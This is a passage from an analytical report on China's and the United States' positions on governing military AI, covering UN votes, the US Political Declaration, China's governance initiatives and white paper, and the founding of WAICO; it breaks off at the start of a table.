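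### Support for talks on military AI

China has been much more willing to discuss military AI in general at the Assembly. The 2024 resolution on this subject, 79/239, requested governments' views, and China sent its submission to the Secretary-General in April 2025. The 2025 resolution scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 on the Secretary-General's report, including its account of existing and proposed norms.

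China voted for the 2025 resolution and for all fourteen paragraphs that were put to a separate vote. More than 60 countries sponsored the resolution, including Pakistan, but China did not.

In an October 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made the same distinction. It preferred the CCW for LAWS, but for military AI more broadly it asked all parties to look for common ground "through dialogue and cooperation" and to build an open, just and effective mechanism for security governance. It did not say that this mechanism had to be in the CCW.

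A practical reason to treat LAWS and other military uses of AI differently is that the GGE in Geneva may discuss only LAWS, so an Assembly discussion of other uses doesn't take any topics away from it.

The exchanges also required little of China. Governments were to share views on the report, and nobody could use the meeting to impose a rule on the Chinese military. A state can support such talks because it believes in the UN, or because it sees little risk in three days of discussion, and we cannot tell from votes alone which motive applies. The votes do show that China accepts a process that a majority can create over the objections of two major powers, since Russia and the United States both voted against this one.

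### Abstention on nuclear command

In Lima in November 2024, China and the United States said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Less than a year later, neither country supported the 2025 General Assembly resolution on nuclear command, which Mexico proposed.

The resolution is broader than what China had agreed to in Lima. In it, the Assembly demanded that states keep "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. That covers much more than the final decision to launch. A government could promise that a human will make that decision and still want AI to sort radar data, or at least not want to answer to the Assembly about how it does so. It is unclear whether this was China's reason.

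China abstained on the draft in committee, while the other four permanent members of the Security Council, Britain, France, Russia and the United States, voted against it. India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, abstained too, as did many American allies, such as Canada, Germany and Japan. By abstaining, China withheld its support from a principle close to one it had accepted in a bilateral statement.

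This vote counts against the idea that China will accept something from the UN that it would refuse from the United States. China accepted the narrower principle with the United States but declined to vote for the broader one in the General Assembly. A preference for handling the issue in the CCW is also unlikely to explain the vote, because the CCW does not deal with nuclear command. China seems to have judged the text on its content.

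### The UN as such, or consensus?

China can block a decision in the CCW but not in the Assembly. If China really prefers forums where it has a veto, it should be wary of Assembly votes on any subject.

But China does use Assembly majorities when it favors the result. In 2025, it co-sponsored a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. The Assembly adopted it by 177 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against, according to the United Nations. The resolution gave the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that includes China, the primary role in negotiating an agreement and invited it to set up a working group as early as possible.

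The Conference works by consensus even more strictly than the CCW. New Zealand complained in November 2025 that the Conference requires consensus even on procedural matters and has persistently failed to negotiate disarmament agreements, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025). China was happy for an Assembly majority to press this consensus body to get to work on space weapons, but it abstained when the Assembly did much the same with the CCW on autonomous weapons. The forums and the pressure are comparable, but the subjects differ, and so does how much China wants an agreement on each.

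A state might still worry about the Assembly, with good reason, because it can adopt by vote a text that was blocked in a forum requiring consensus. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the UN conference negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later, with China abstaining. In 2023, at the same meeting where China explained its vote on LAWS, Cuba and Iran were still complaining about the treaty's lack of consensus. If the GGE produces a complete text on autonomous weapons and one or two states block it, supporters could try the same route.

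A Chinese diplomat could therefore reasonably regard even a modest Assembly resolution as a first step toward bypassing the talks in Geneva. But China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, so its objection to how the Assembly adopted the treaty did not last. The LAWS resolutions have also so far supported the CCW instead of replacing it. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked CCW members to finish their work, and the GGE still handles the subject.

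China supports UN discussion of military AI, by majority vote if necessary, but it wants a forum with a veto for the one area where binding rules are realistic. In the nuclear vote, it also declined to support a non-binding UN text that concerned its own forces. These positions don't fit a simple preference for either the UN or consensus, though most large military powers would probably find the combination natural.

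### The American change of vote

The United States' voting record changed more than China's between 2023 and 2025. The United States voted for the LAWS resolution in 2023 and for the resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against resolutions on both subjects.

*A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes the American explanation for the vote on military AI. The United States said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" that would put AI and the American military under central control. It also called UN decisions about the future of AI "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and warned that they would hold back innovation.

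The resolution hardly matches this description, since it arranged three days of informal talks. The American delegation was objecting to where such talks might lead. That concern is legitimate, because in diplomacy a report often leads to a meeting and a meeting to a draft. China made a rather similar complaint in 2023, when it said that merely requesting a report would have a negative impact.

Bjertén and Varella attribute the American change to the shift in US policy after the president's re-election, so China was not the main cause. They list other reversals from the same session. The United States demanded a vote on the outer space resolution, which the committee had adopted without one since 2020, and was the only country to vote against the resolution on the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The United States was reconsidering so much UN business at once that it was unlikely to make an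 exception for AI.

In the votes on individual paragraphs, the United States supported seven of the eleven on LAWS but only one of the fourteen on military AI in general. On three of those fourteen, it cast the committee's only vote against. One possible explanation, beyond the official one, is that LAWS already have a forum in which Washington holds a veto, while military AI in general has no such forum. If so, the consensus rule matters at least as much to the United States as to China.

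Up to 2024, an American official could point out that Washington was supporting UN work on autonomous weapons while Beijing held back. By the end of 2025, China was voting for a UN discussion of military AI that the United States opposed outright. If China had then insisted on discussing military AI only at the UN, the two countries would have had no common forum for military AI as a whole. But the United States objected to global governance, and a direct line between the two governments for reporting a malfunctioning drone would not create any. Nor did China argue in these votes that governments could not hold bilateral talks outside the UN.

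The choice of forum would matter more for shared principles. None of the three 2025 resolutions had the support of both China and the United States, so negotiators could not copy agreed UN language on military AI from them. The GGE's September 2026 report, which neither country blocked, would be a better source.

### The paired resolutions on civilian AI

In 2024, China and the United States co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on non-military AI. In March, the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American initiative on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July, it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese initiative on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote.

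The American resolution put safety and trustworthiness in a document that every UN member could accept. The Chinese resolution gave more weight to unequal access to AI, which Beijing had also raised in its Global AI Governance Initiative. Each government could support the other's resolution without giving up its own priorities.

Both resolutions left out military uses, and the exchange of sponsorship probably would not have worked otherwise. If the texts had included weapons, the drafters would have had to decide whether to cover all autonomous weapons or only lethal ones, how much human control to require, and whether the CCW should handle the matter instead. Russia and others would have had more reason to ask for a vote. Most importantly, a promise to make AI systems safe and transparent means something different when the system guides a missile and the promise is made partly to the country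 it might be aimed at. For civilian AI, the two governments could endorse testing and risk management without implying that they would show each other their weapons.

This makes the two resolutions a limited precedent for safety exchange between the two militaries. They show that China will put its name to an American text on AI safety, and that rivalry did not prevent either country from giving the other a diplomatic success. But they cover only general principles, in the one area where agreeing on them requires the fewest concessions.

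Even repeating the success of 2024 with a new pair of civilian resolutions may have become harder. In explaining its 2025 vote, the United States objected to deciding the future of AI at the UN, an objection that covers civilian AI as well as weapons. Washington would have to accept a role for the UN that it had just strongly rejected, so the obstacle may now lie more with the United States than with China.

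## The US declaration that China did not join

The United States was once less wary of international texts on military AI. On 16 February 2023 it proposed one, the Political Declaration, at the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said, "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. China attended and, like the United States, signed the summit's general "call to action". It did not endorse the US declaration and recommended working through the UN, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

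### Ten measures and nearly sixty endorsers

Pentagon and State Department officials, including Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, developed the declaration with allies and partners. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) trace several of its measures to American practice. The measure on bias comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The one on senior oversight has a precedent in the reviews that the Pentagon requires before it formally develops an autonomous weapon and again before it fields one.

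The United States issued a revised version in November 2023, and other states endorsed this version. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures, lettered A to J. Under the declaration, governments should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure they use military AI lawfully, and senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications". Militaries should test systems throughout their life cycle and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The remaining measures cover topics such as training, bias and record-keeping.

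The declaration covers much more than the Geneva talks do because, as Steene and Jenks explain, "military AI capabilities" include decision support and even payroll software.

Endorsing states also promised to publicize their commitment and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. They would continue discussions among themselves and could refine the ten measures or add new ones. The text says these discussions do not prejudice talks on related subjects in other forums.

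Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. Twelve days later there were 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 54 in March 2024. Growth then slowed, and in October the deputy defense secretary put the number at close to 60 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Around the time of the first meeting, TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* listed Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the states that were missing. Several of these are American partners rather than rivals.

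The first meeting took place near Washington in March 2024. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes 46 endorsing governments and 14 observer countries, which formed three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the assurance group, which took the most technical measures: defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure. Canada and Portugal led the accountability group, which covered training, appropriate care and auditable documentation. Austria led the oversight group, which covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias.

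A Pentagon official also walked the delegates through the department's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide to applying the principles. This was safety exchange at level 3, testing and legal review. China does not seem to have attended. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that the countries whose military AI "should worry us the most are not present". But the toolkit was part of an effort to publish such material, so Chinese engineers could probably read some of what the delegates saw without their government endorsing anything.

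### Clause by clause

China's fullest statement on military AI in general is the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued 14 months before the American declaration. The ministry addressed the subject again in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), its submission to the UN secretary-general. China's 2022 working paper deals mainly with autonomous weapons but covers some points that the other two do not. The table compares each American measure with the closest passage in these three papers.

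| Measure | The declaration | Nearest Chinese passage | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Military organizations adopt the principles | 2025: each country improves its own laws and ethical guidelines to suit national conditions | Loose |
| B | Steps such as legal reviews; better protection of civilians | 2021: new weapons comply with humanitarian law; fewer collateral casualties | Close, but no mention of reviews |
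| C | Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | 2021: tiered regulation and an accountability mechanism | Partial |
| D | As little unintended bias as possible | None | Missing |
| E | Personnel exercise appropriate care | 2022: people who develop and use the weapons observe ethics and the law | Close |
| F | A state's own defense staff can audit methods, data and documentation | None | Missing |
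| G | Users understand a system's limits and do not trust it too readily | 2021: necessary training for operators | Close, but no mention of excessive trust |
| H | Explicit, well-defined uses | 2021: no premature use of technologies that may cause serious harm | Loose |
| I | Rigorous testing throughout the life cycle | 2025: testing and assessment based on levels of risk | Close |
| J | Safeguards against failure, such as deactivation | 2021: weapons under human control, with efforts to let people suspend them at any time | Close |

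China's papers come close to five of the ten measures and do not contradict any. The two sides reason alike about testing. Steene and Jenks write that tests should be more rigorous when a failure would matter more, which is much the same idea as China's levels of risk. China's wording on stopping a weapon is stricter, because the declaration mentions deactivation only as one example of a safeguard. But measure J applies to every kind of military AI, while the Chinese sentence covers only weapons. Bias, one of the two missing subjects, is no longer much of a difference, since it is included in the guidance on autonomous weapons that China let pass in Geneva in September 2026.

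A navy might want software to rank ships on a radar screen by how threatening they look. Under the declaration, it would define what the software is for, test it for that use, train the crew and keep records that its own auditors can check. A senior official would oversee the project if a mistake could start a fight. Under the Chinese papers, the navy would assign the software a level of risk, test it accordingly, train the crew and hold a human responsible for the result. The declaration involves more paperwork, but the safety work would be similar. Neither approach would require the navy to show its test results to another country. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the declaration's auditing measure gives outsiders no right to inspect.

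The Chinese papers also include demands that the declaration lacks, above all that major powers forgo "absolute military advantage". The United States was unlikely to accept this, since keeping a technological lead was a large part of its strategy. The declaration covers how militaries can use AI carefully, but not how much military power a state should gain from it. In the 2021 paper, China also calls for self-restraint in research, limits on the military use of AI data, and help for developing countries with governance.

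Nothing obvious in the ten measures explains why China refused them. If Beijing objected to the substance, it was probably to the lack of limits on great powers or to the promises about what endorsers would do next. China's secretive military might not want to release information about implementation, although the word "appropriate" lets each government decide how much to release.

### Beijing's reasons and the American replies

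Chinese officials seldom say why they have rejected a particular text. After China declined to back the document of the 2024 summit in Seoul, a foreign ministry spokesperson listed China's principles and said that other delegations had received them well, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). China's main objection was to a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That objection cannot explain China's absence from the US declaration, whose November 2023 text does not mention nuclear weapons.

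In an arms control white paper of November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" made by "certain country blocs". It argues that such rules cannot replace universally accepted norms or justify sanctions against other countries. The passage covers outer space and cyberspace as well as AI, and does not name the American declaration.

This is weak as a complaint about membership, because any state could endorse the declaration, and 14 countries attended the first meeting without doing so. When 51 states had endorsed it, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that they were "not just the usual suspects", as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration*. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that Libya and the Dominican Republic had joined. Austria,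 which is neutral, led a working group.

China has a better case about authorship. The declaration began as an American text, and Breaking Defense reported that the agenda of the March 2024 meeting leaned heavily on the Pentagon's approach. A new endorser could help refine the measures, but only after accepting the existing ten. There appears to be no public record of Washington offering Beijing a part in the drafting, or of Beijing asking for one. Mallory Stewart, then assistant secretary of state, answered this kind of criticism by saying that "we don't have a monopoly on good ideas". She also argued that governments needed a place to discuss practical problems in private, alongside the UN and the larger summits. China can hardly object to single authorship as such, because its own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was also one government's text.

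China also has a grievance about technology. In the 2021 paper, it opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and asked countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science. According to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, American controls on exports of advanced chips are a key limit on China's defense AI. Beijing may see an invitation to responsible conduct from the government that restricts those chips as an attempt to keep a lead. The American officials who promoted the declaration did not address this. They could have replied that the controls exist partly because of Chinese military AI, and that a voluntary pledge would not remove that concern.

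Analysts who spoke to Wang in 2023 gave a less flattering explanation, that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. Jin Liang, a journalist at Beijing Daily, made a similar point in February 2026, writing that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room for its own research and deployment, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin was explaining why China refused a later summit text, and also argued that phrases such as "responsible use" are vague and that the existing framework could entrench Western dominance. In Jin's view, both powers fear that a rival would break promises that nobody can verify. That fear would apply equally to promises made in bilateral talks.

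The call to action in The Hague offers some evidence on whether China stayed out of the declaration because the United States sponsored it. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that all the permanent members of the Security Council except Russia agreed to the call. China was therefore willing to sign a text from outside the UN, at a meeting organized by two American allies, on the same day that it did not join the American declaration. But the call to action was much more modest than the declaration, so the two differed in more than their sponsor. Most likely, Beijing found little to fear in the ten measures but saw no advantage in joining a process that Washington led and could keep developing.

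### Washington steps back

The American process did not last long enough to put much pressure on China. According to Just Security, the endorsers had planned a second full meeting for 2025, but the process stopped when the administration changed that year. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, which Horowitz wrote with Kahn after leaving government, also describes the declaration's training and advice for other militaries as work "previously done". The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn. The text still exists, and other governments can keep their pledges, but the United States no longer calls the meetings.

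The change fits the Trump administration's wider policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulation. It also set out to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and to have allies adopt American export controls, as Grantland and colleagues report. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". It allows "any lawful use" of AI, a much looser standard than the declaration's ten measures on how to build, test and supervise it.

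US policy still includes some of the declaration's content. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that makes accountability a central pillar and keeps commanders responsible for meeting their obligations, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This resembles the declaration's call for a responsible human chain of command, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI date from Trump's first term. The administration seems to object mostly to international norm-building.

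The United States also still works through coalitions on technology. In November 2026 officials from the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, India, Israel and Japan, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration aims to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). China did not sign it. India and Israel had not joined the declaration on military AI, so a government may be willing to join an American group that protects technology but not one that sets standards for its armed forces.

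### An objection without its main target

The American retreat removed one obstacle for China, but Beijing still did not support a text that Washington neither led nor signed. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, backed a document on responsible military AI, while China and the United States both opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). This suggests that American sponsorship was not China's main objection. The text, published by the summit process REAIM, does not mention nuclear weapons and describes itself as a complement to work at the UN. It also suggests voluntary crisis communication to prevent unintended escalation. Seven months later, the two governments agreed to set up their own incident channel.

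American sponsorship was therefore not necessary for China to refuse. Jin's remarks about Western dominance suggest that Beijing may distrust texts by American allies even when Washington does not take part. It may also simply want fewer shared commitments. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because a government that wants to avoid commitments also has reason to complain about who wrote the text.

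The declaration might have been a target of China's objection to blocs, but its meetings had stopped by the time China published its white paper. The complaint about exclusive rules now fits American groups on chips and AI technology better than anything Washington is doing on military conduct. This could still affect safety exchange, because a Chinese negotiator who sees export controls as part of the same policy might ask for concessions on them before discussing how the two militaries test their systems. Moving the talks to the UN would not settle that dispute over technology.

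The retreat makes bilateral contact easier in one respect. American officials no longer have a declaration they want China to endorse, so the two sides could discuss testing or emergency shutdown without deciding whose principles they were applying. The two sets of papers overlap enough to give them plenty to start with. But both sides have also lost an active group of governments comparing methods, which China might have joined as an observer.

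China and the United States also have fewer forums to choose from now that neither favors the summits. Direct talks are the only format outside Geneva that both have recently chosen for military AI.

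## China's own AI governance plans, 2023 to 2026

China issued its own plans while the American declaration gained endorsers and then stalled. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, the broader Global Governance Initiative in September and an arms control white paper in November. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an organization for AI cooperation, which China had proposed a year earlier. Any Chinese principle against holding safety talks with Washington alone would probably appear in these documents, although most of them have little to do with armed forces.

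### One sentence on military use, then none

Xi presented the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. A few days later, China (2023) sent the text to the UN secretary-general, who circulated it as a General Assembly document. Circulation did not mean that other governments had endorsed it.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has one sentence on military use, in which China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible when they research, develop and use military AI. It comes at the end of a paragraph that also deals with terrorists and organized crime, and it does not mention any weapon, forum or procedure. China also calls in the Initiative for AI that "always remains under human control", but addresses that demand to research and development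 organizations in general, not to military commanders.

In the last paragraph, China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on creating an international institution to govern AI. It does not say there that governments may discuss AI only at the UN.

The passage on exclusive groups is narrower than summaries suggest. China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", which covers only groups with that purpose. The next sentence is about supply chains, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which suggests that China was thinking mainly of American restrictions on chips. As worded, the objection would not apply to a telephone line between two navies, because that would not stop any country from developing AI.

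The Initiative's provisions on sharing are generous but vague. China calls on all countries to exchange more information, share best practices and cooperate on technology for governing AI. It also wants a system for testing AI according to levels of risk. When China launched the Initiative, Global Times quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson offering exchanges and practical cooperation "with all sides", which in principle would include the United States.

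The Action Plan is longer and more practical. Its thirteen points cover topics including data centers, open-source software, energy use and technical standards. The full text (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025) does not mention military use, weapons, armed forces or the law of armed conflict. The closest passage is the point on AI safety, which calls for ways to prevent "misuse and abuse" and to respond to emergencies, but the surrounding sentences are about training data, personal information and tracing AI services. Another point calls on public bodies to assess the safety of their AI systems regularly, and its examples are healthcare, education and transport.

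The omission matters because this plan's phrase "take the U.N. as the main channel" seems to support the view that China wants to handle everything at the UN. The phrase comes from a point about the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and the stated goal is to help developing countries close the digital divide. This wording gives a Chinese official no grounds for refusing to discuss drone testing. Three months later, China did call the UN the "main channel" for conventional arms control, but in a separate statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

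The omission also weakens the hopeful reading of the plan. China proposes sharing information about AI safety risks and encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. This requires testers to agree on what to measure and how many failures to tolerate, which is close to the third level of safety exchange, shared testing procedures. But the plan presents this as support for developing countries with civilian AI, and it does not commit the Chinese military to disclose anything.

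China may have left out military use because it wanted a text that many governments could support without arguing about weapons. That approach had worked in 2024 for its General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Alternatively, the officials who wrote the plan may not have been responsible for defense. China also left out the complaint about exclusive groups, and asks countries only to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

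The UN is the main channel but not the only one, even for civilian AI. For technical standards, the plan names the International Telecommunication Union, which is a UN agency, and two organizations outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

### The white paper on arms control

Four months later, China returned to military AI in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which has a section on the subject. Much of the section repeats the position papers: humans bear ultimate responsibility, weapons stay under human control, and humanitarian law applies. China also sees a need for a quality control system and a "risk response mechanism" in military AI, but does not explain whether other countries would take part in either.

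The white paper is firmer than the earlier plans about where governments should make rules. China says the UN should play a "pivotal role" in creating a framework and standards for emerging fields, including AI. For military AI, it supports an international mechanism open to every country and based on broad consensus. In the chapter on arms control in general, China "rejects attempts to replace the UN platform". This is the closest statement in these texts to an objection to talks outside the UN.

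Yet the same chapter ends by endorsing such talks. China says that it "facilitates bilateral and multilateral exchanges" and has set up consultations on arms control and nonproliferation with more than 20 countries and international organizations. China evidently saw no conflict between defending the UN and holding bilateral talks.

The examples in the passages on nuclear weapons include China's agreement with Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and its warning to "relevant countries" before it launched an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. China also takes credit for its part in talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council, who issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war in January 2022 and have compiled two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms. The glossary serves the same purpose that agreed definitions would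 serve in talks about military AI.

These talks have closer ties to the UN system than a China–US dialogue would, because the five are also the nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, they are safety talks held in a small, closed group. China argues that "there are no measures to reduce nuclear risks that can be universally applied", since nuclear states differ so much in their forces, policies and surroundings. It uses this argument to resist measures that other powers propose. But if risk reduction has to fit particular countries, an assembly of 193 states is poorly suited to working out the details.

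The white paper's position on openness is less encouraging. China holds that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, and that openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind at present. If Beijing takes the same view of military AI, it will readily discuss principles but be reluctant to share test results or records of failures. That would limit the third and fourth levels of exchange in any forum, including the UN.

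In the white paper, China also accuses "a certain country", clearly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" and provoking confrontation between blocs. The cybersecurity section lists dialogues with Russia, France, Germany, the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but none with the United States. Since China is willing to discuss cybersecurity with individual governments, the omission probably has more to do with its relations with Washington than with any rule about forums.

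The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* calls the document "a qualitative leap" from China's 2005 arms control white paper, because it has a chapter on "leading" security governance in emerging fields and treats shaping norms in those fields as a task for China. This ambition is compatible with sincere support for the UN, since a government that wants to lead in writing rules may well prefer a forum where most members are developing countries whose concerns it claims to share.

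The Global Governance Initiative, which Xi put forward in September 2025, covers the international order as a whole. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, applied it to military AI at the UN's informal exchanges on the subject on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen said the initiative offers guidance for governing emerging technologies. He called for multilateral consultations, a consensus-based framework with universal participation, and human control of weapons at all times.

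Shen also asked for the UN to play "an appropriate role", which is weaker than the white paper's "pivotal role". The wording comes from an English summary of a speech, so the difference may mean nothing. The summary does not mention exclusive groups, bilateral talks or sharing test methods.

### An independent organization in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization in July 2025, at the same Shanghai conference where China issued the Action Plan, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026.

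The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. This means WAICO is not part of the UN. Following the Charter does not create a formal link, just as NATO's founding treaty affirms the Charter's purposes without making NATO a UN body.

WAICO does have the secretary-general's political support. António Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That description understates a change of course. In 2023 China had supported discussions within the UN framework about a new institution, but WAICO's founders created theirs by separate treaty. In the Action Plan, China also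 supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, so the UN and WAICO will both be working on AI.

Of the 29 original signatories, 10 are African, 12 are Asian, and the rest include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Serbia and Russia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the organization had 38 members, not including the United States.

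China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first member to approve it. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that preparations for full operation were still under way. There is therefore no record yet of how WAICO makes decisions in practice or how much influence its host has over them.

The published descriptions of WAICO's work are civilian. RCC, a regional communications body that includes six of WAICO's founding members, lists the organization's three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. WAICO's aims include wider access to AI and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" systems. The official summaries mention neither a military task nor a clause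 that excludes military matters.

At the same conference, China's main economic planning agency and other departments also issued a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that the conference also produced a plan on the ethical governance of AI.

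WAICO could still affect military AI indirectly. For example, its members might agree on a way to measure how well image-recognition systems perform in fog, which a company could use for delivery robots and an arms manufacturer for reconnaissance drones. Chinese and American engineers might later find it easier to compare military tests if both already knew the civilian method, but the standard would not affect whether either military wanted to compare them.

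### Is WAICO a coalition of China's own?

In its white paper, China objected to rules written by "certain country blocs". Eight months later, it hosted the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that it had proposed. The United States did not join. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* calls WAICO a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules. Analysts cited by TNW see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7 process.

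Beijing says that WAICO is open to anyone and is meant to include countries that others have left out. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China hoped more countries would join and that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Xinhua reported. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued that technology was advancing quickly while its governance remained fragmented, with developing countries seriously underrepresented.

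China has consistently appealed to developing countries. In the 2023 Initiative, it called for equal rights to develop and use AI and for a stronger voice for developing countries. The Action Plan adds practical offers, such as joint laboratories, training programs and help with computing infrastructure. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind", according to TNW. The wording is a little skeptical, but the diplomat also said that China had been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity. Governments that need computing power or trained staff have good reasons to join, whatever they think of China's rivalry with Washington.

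The answer addresses the charge of exclusivity better than the charge of coalition-building. WAICO does not appear to exclude anyone or stop outsiders from developing AI, so it is not an exclusive group in the sense of the 2023 Initiative. But it is still a group of willing states organized around one major power. The American declaration on military AI was also open to all states and had more endorsers than WAICO has members, so if open membership is enough to defend WAICO, it is enough to defend the declaration.

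China has worked through smaller groups before, and this can be part of the same effort as its work at the UN. According to the white paper, it has an agreement on information security with the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security grouping. In 2011 it drafted a code of conduct on the same subject with Russia and others, and they submitted it to the UN General Assembly.

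Governments that endorsed the declaration made promises about how their armed forces would use AI. Judging by the published summaries, WAICO's members have made no such promises. They would struggle to agree on any, because Brazil wants a new protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia opposes one and China has joined neither side. WAICO may become a bloc on technical standards or development aid, but its members are already divided on military AI.

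WAICO also makes it harder for China to refuse bilateral talks merely because they are outside the UN, since China founded WAICO as an independent body outside the UN. Chinese officials would say that WAICO complements the UN rather than replacing it. An American negotiator could say the same of a channel for reporting AI incidents, probably with more justification, since the UN has no comparable channel to displace.

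China's appeal to developing countries might still limit what it is willing to agree with Washington. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and China tells its partners much the same. If Beijing and Washington then published a code for military AI and invited everyone else to follow it, WAICO's members could fairly ask why they had been given no say. They would have less reason to object if the two countries agreed to call each other when a drone strays off course. The promise to developing countries therefore makes some bilateral agreements more awkward than others, without ruling them all out.

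In July 2026, as ministers gathered in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement, the Chinese and American governments were preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump, TNW reported.

### Clauses on exchange between major powers

None of the texts has a clause about talks between China and the United States. The passages that bear on such talks most closely are these:

| Text | Closest to a restriction | Closest to encouragement | Military AI |
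|---|---|---|---|
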